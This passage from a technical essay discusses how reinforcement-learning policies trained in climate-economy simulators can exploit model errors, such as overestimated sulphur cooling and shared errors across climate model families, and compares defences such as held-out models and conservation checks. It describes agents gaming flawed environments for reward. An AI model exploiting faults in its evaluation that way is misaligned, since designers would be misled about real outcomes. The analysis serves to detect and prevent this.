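None of the agents' actions increases sulphur emissions, and only the energy action reduces them, at the same rate as fossil carbon dioxide. But an agent can keep the cooling effect of sulphur by cutting methane instead of cleaning up its energy supply. The short horizon encourages this, because the cooling disappears soon after the sulphur does, while the benefit of lower carbon dioxide builds up over decades. In the ten-agent game, some agents settled on nearly the maximum methane cuts and others on moderate energy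 cuts. The agents' costs and damages also differed, so the results don't show whether sulphur influenced the choice.

If designers added an action that changed sulphur alone, agents could be rewarded for more pollution because sulphur has a cooling effect. The emulator's estimate of that effect would matter much more, and emulators often learn it badly. In *Optimal scenario design for climate emulation*, Womack, Bouabid and colleagues (2026) trained an emulator on six standard emission scenarios, in which the different gases tend to rise and fall together. The emulator learned their combined effect but overestimated the cooling from sulphur. In a scenario where people inject sulphur to limit warming, it predicted too little warming once the injections began.

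In many of their tests, each gas stayed within the range of the training data and only the combination was new, so designers who check one variable at a time would find nothing wrong. The CICERO-SCM researchers reduced this risk by varying the five gases independently. Womack and colleagues instead used an optimiser to design more informative training scenarios. Training on one of these scenarios cut the emulator's typical error across all their sets of test scenarios by 53% compared with training on the six standard ones.

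### How independent the models are

Agreement between models is strong evidence only if their errors are independent. In *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*, Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019) explain that climate modelling groups share ideas, formulas, evaluation data and even sections of code. They cite a study by Boé, who counted the components that models share and found that having even one in common, such as the ocean or the sea ice, made two models' results measurably more alike.

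Kuma (2023) traced the code of 167 models and found 12 main families (*Climate Model Code Genealogy and Its Relation to Climate Feedbacks and Sensitivity*). Models in the same family often have similar climate properties, so testing a learned policy in a second model from the same family may add little.

A short calculation shows how much shared errors matter. Suppose that n models have errors with the same standard deviation σ, and that the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the error in their average is

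σ² · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

With 24 models and a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 0.33σ², about the same as for three independent models. Adding more models with the same correlation can't reduce it below 0.3σ². The models also differ less from one another than from reality, because the errors they share don't make them disagree. Jewson and Hawkins (2009), in *CMIP3 ensemble spread, model similarity, and climate prediction uncertainty*, concluded that the spread of an earlier generation of climate models most likely understates the real uncertainty for this reason.

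Near-duplicate models can also shift an average. *Towards reliable projections of global mean surface temperature* (2021) estimates the chance that warming will exceed 2 °C in RCP4.5 at 72% with 13 selected models and 85% with all 24, which include closely related ones. An agent trained equally on all 24 would therefore train on more hot futures, simply because some groups contributed several versions of a model.

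Minimax regret avoids this particular problem. Adding a second copy of model C to the invented example would raise the average score of medium cuts above that of slow cuts, 82.0 to 79.5, so the policy chosen by averaging would change from slow cuts to medium cuts. Each policy's largest regret would stay the same.

*Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities* (2020) warns that testing a finding in the next generation of models proves less if modeling groups have kept their old code. But it adds that many groups had recently rewritten their cloud formulas, which made the newest generation partly independent of earlier ones. Clouds are a major source of disagreement about climate sensitivity, so a test in a model with new cloud code could still reveal a good deal about an agent that controls emissions.

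### The defences compared

Designers have several ways to stop an agent from relying on a model's errors, and each covers different faults:

| Defence | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training on a mix of models | Errors in one or a few models | Errors that most models share |
| Worst-case or minimax-regret training | Policies that fail badly in some models | Shared errors, and one extreme model can decide the result |
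| Limits on leaving the calibrated range | Gains from extrapolation | Errors within the range |
| Testing in a held-out model | Policies that depend on the training models | Errors that the held-out model shares |
| Conservation checks between modules | Quantities that vanish or count twice | Wrong values that still add up |

Conservation checks are the best place to start, because they are easy to run and don't depend on agreement between models. In RICE-N, checking that one region's exports equal another's imports plus tariff revenue would have exposed the missing money before anyone trained an agent. A similar check would have found the forest area that never reached CESM. But a climate module that conserves carbon can still simulate warming that is too slow, and no conservation law applies to a damage function.

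Limits on the range work best when they cover running totals and combinations as well as yearly changes, but they exclude good policies along with bad ones. For example, a ban on net carbon removal would rule out the minimax policy, which relies on net removal after 2050. Designers could instead let the agent leave the range and record when it does, so they know which results to check in another model.

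Training on a mix of models could even make a policy more likely to exploit faults the models share, if van der Weij and colleagues are right that varied training favours strategies that work everywhere. Worst-case training doesn't remove shared faults either. Using regret is also difficult in practice, because designers must first find the best score in each model. A solver can do that for DICE, but a game such as RICE-N would need a separate set of agents trained for every version, and poorly trained agents would cause designers to underestimate regret.

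Climate scientists have long used held-out models. In a model-as-truth test, they treat one model as the real world, fit the others to its simulated past and check how well they predict its future. Abramowitz and colleagues describe a case in which models chosen for matching average past temperatures predicted the held-out future well, but those chosen for matching the past warming trend did not. The researchers call such tests "necessary but not sufficient" because shared errors make models resemble one another more than they resemble the real world.

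Designers could improve the test by holding out a whole family of models instead of one member. They could also pick a model that differs in the part the policy relies on most. For example, a policy that delays action until clean energy is cheap needs a test with a different cost module, because a second climate model would reveal little about it.

If a learned policy scores badly in a held-out model, the test doesn't show which model is wrong. A policy that depends on a climate module that warms too slowly would score badly in a more accurate model, but a sound policy would also score badly if the held-out model warmed too slowly. Someone has to find the equation that causes the difference and check it against other evidence. This is possible for the climate's response to a pulse of carbon dioxide, but hardly possible for the damage caused by 5 °C of warming.
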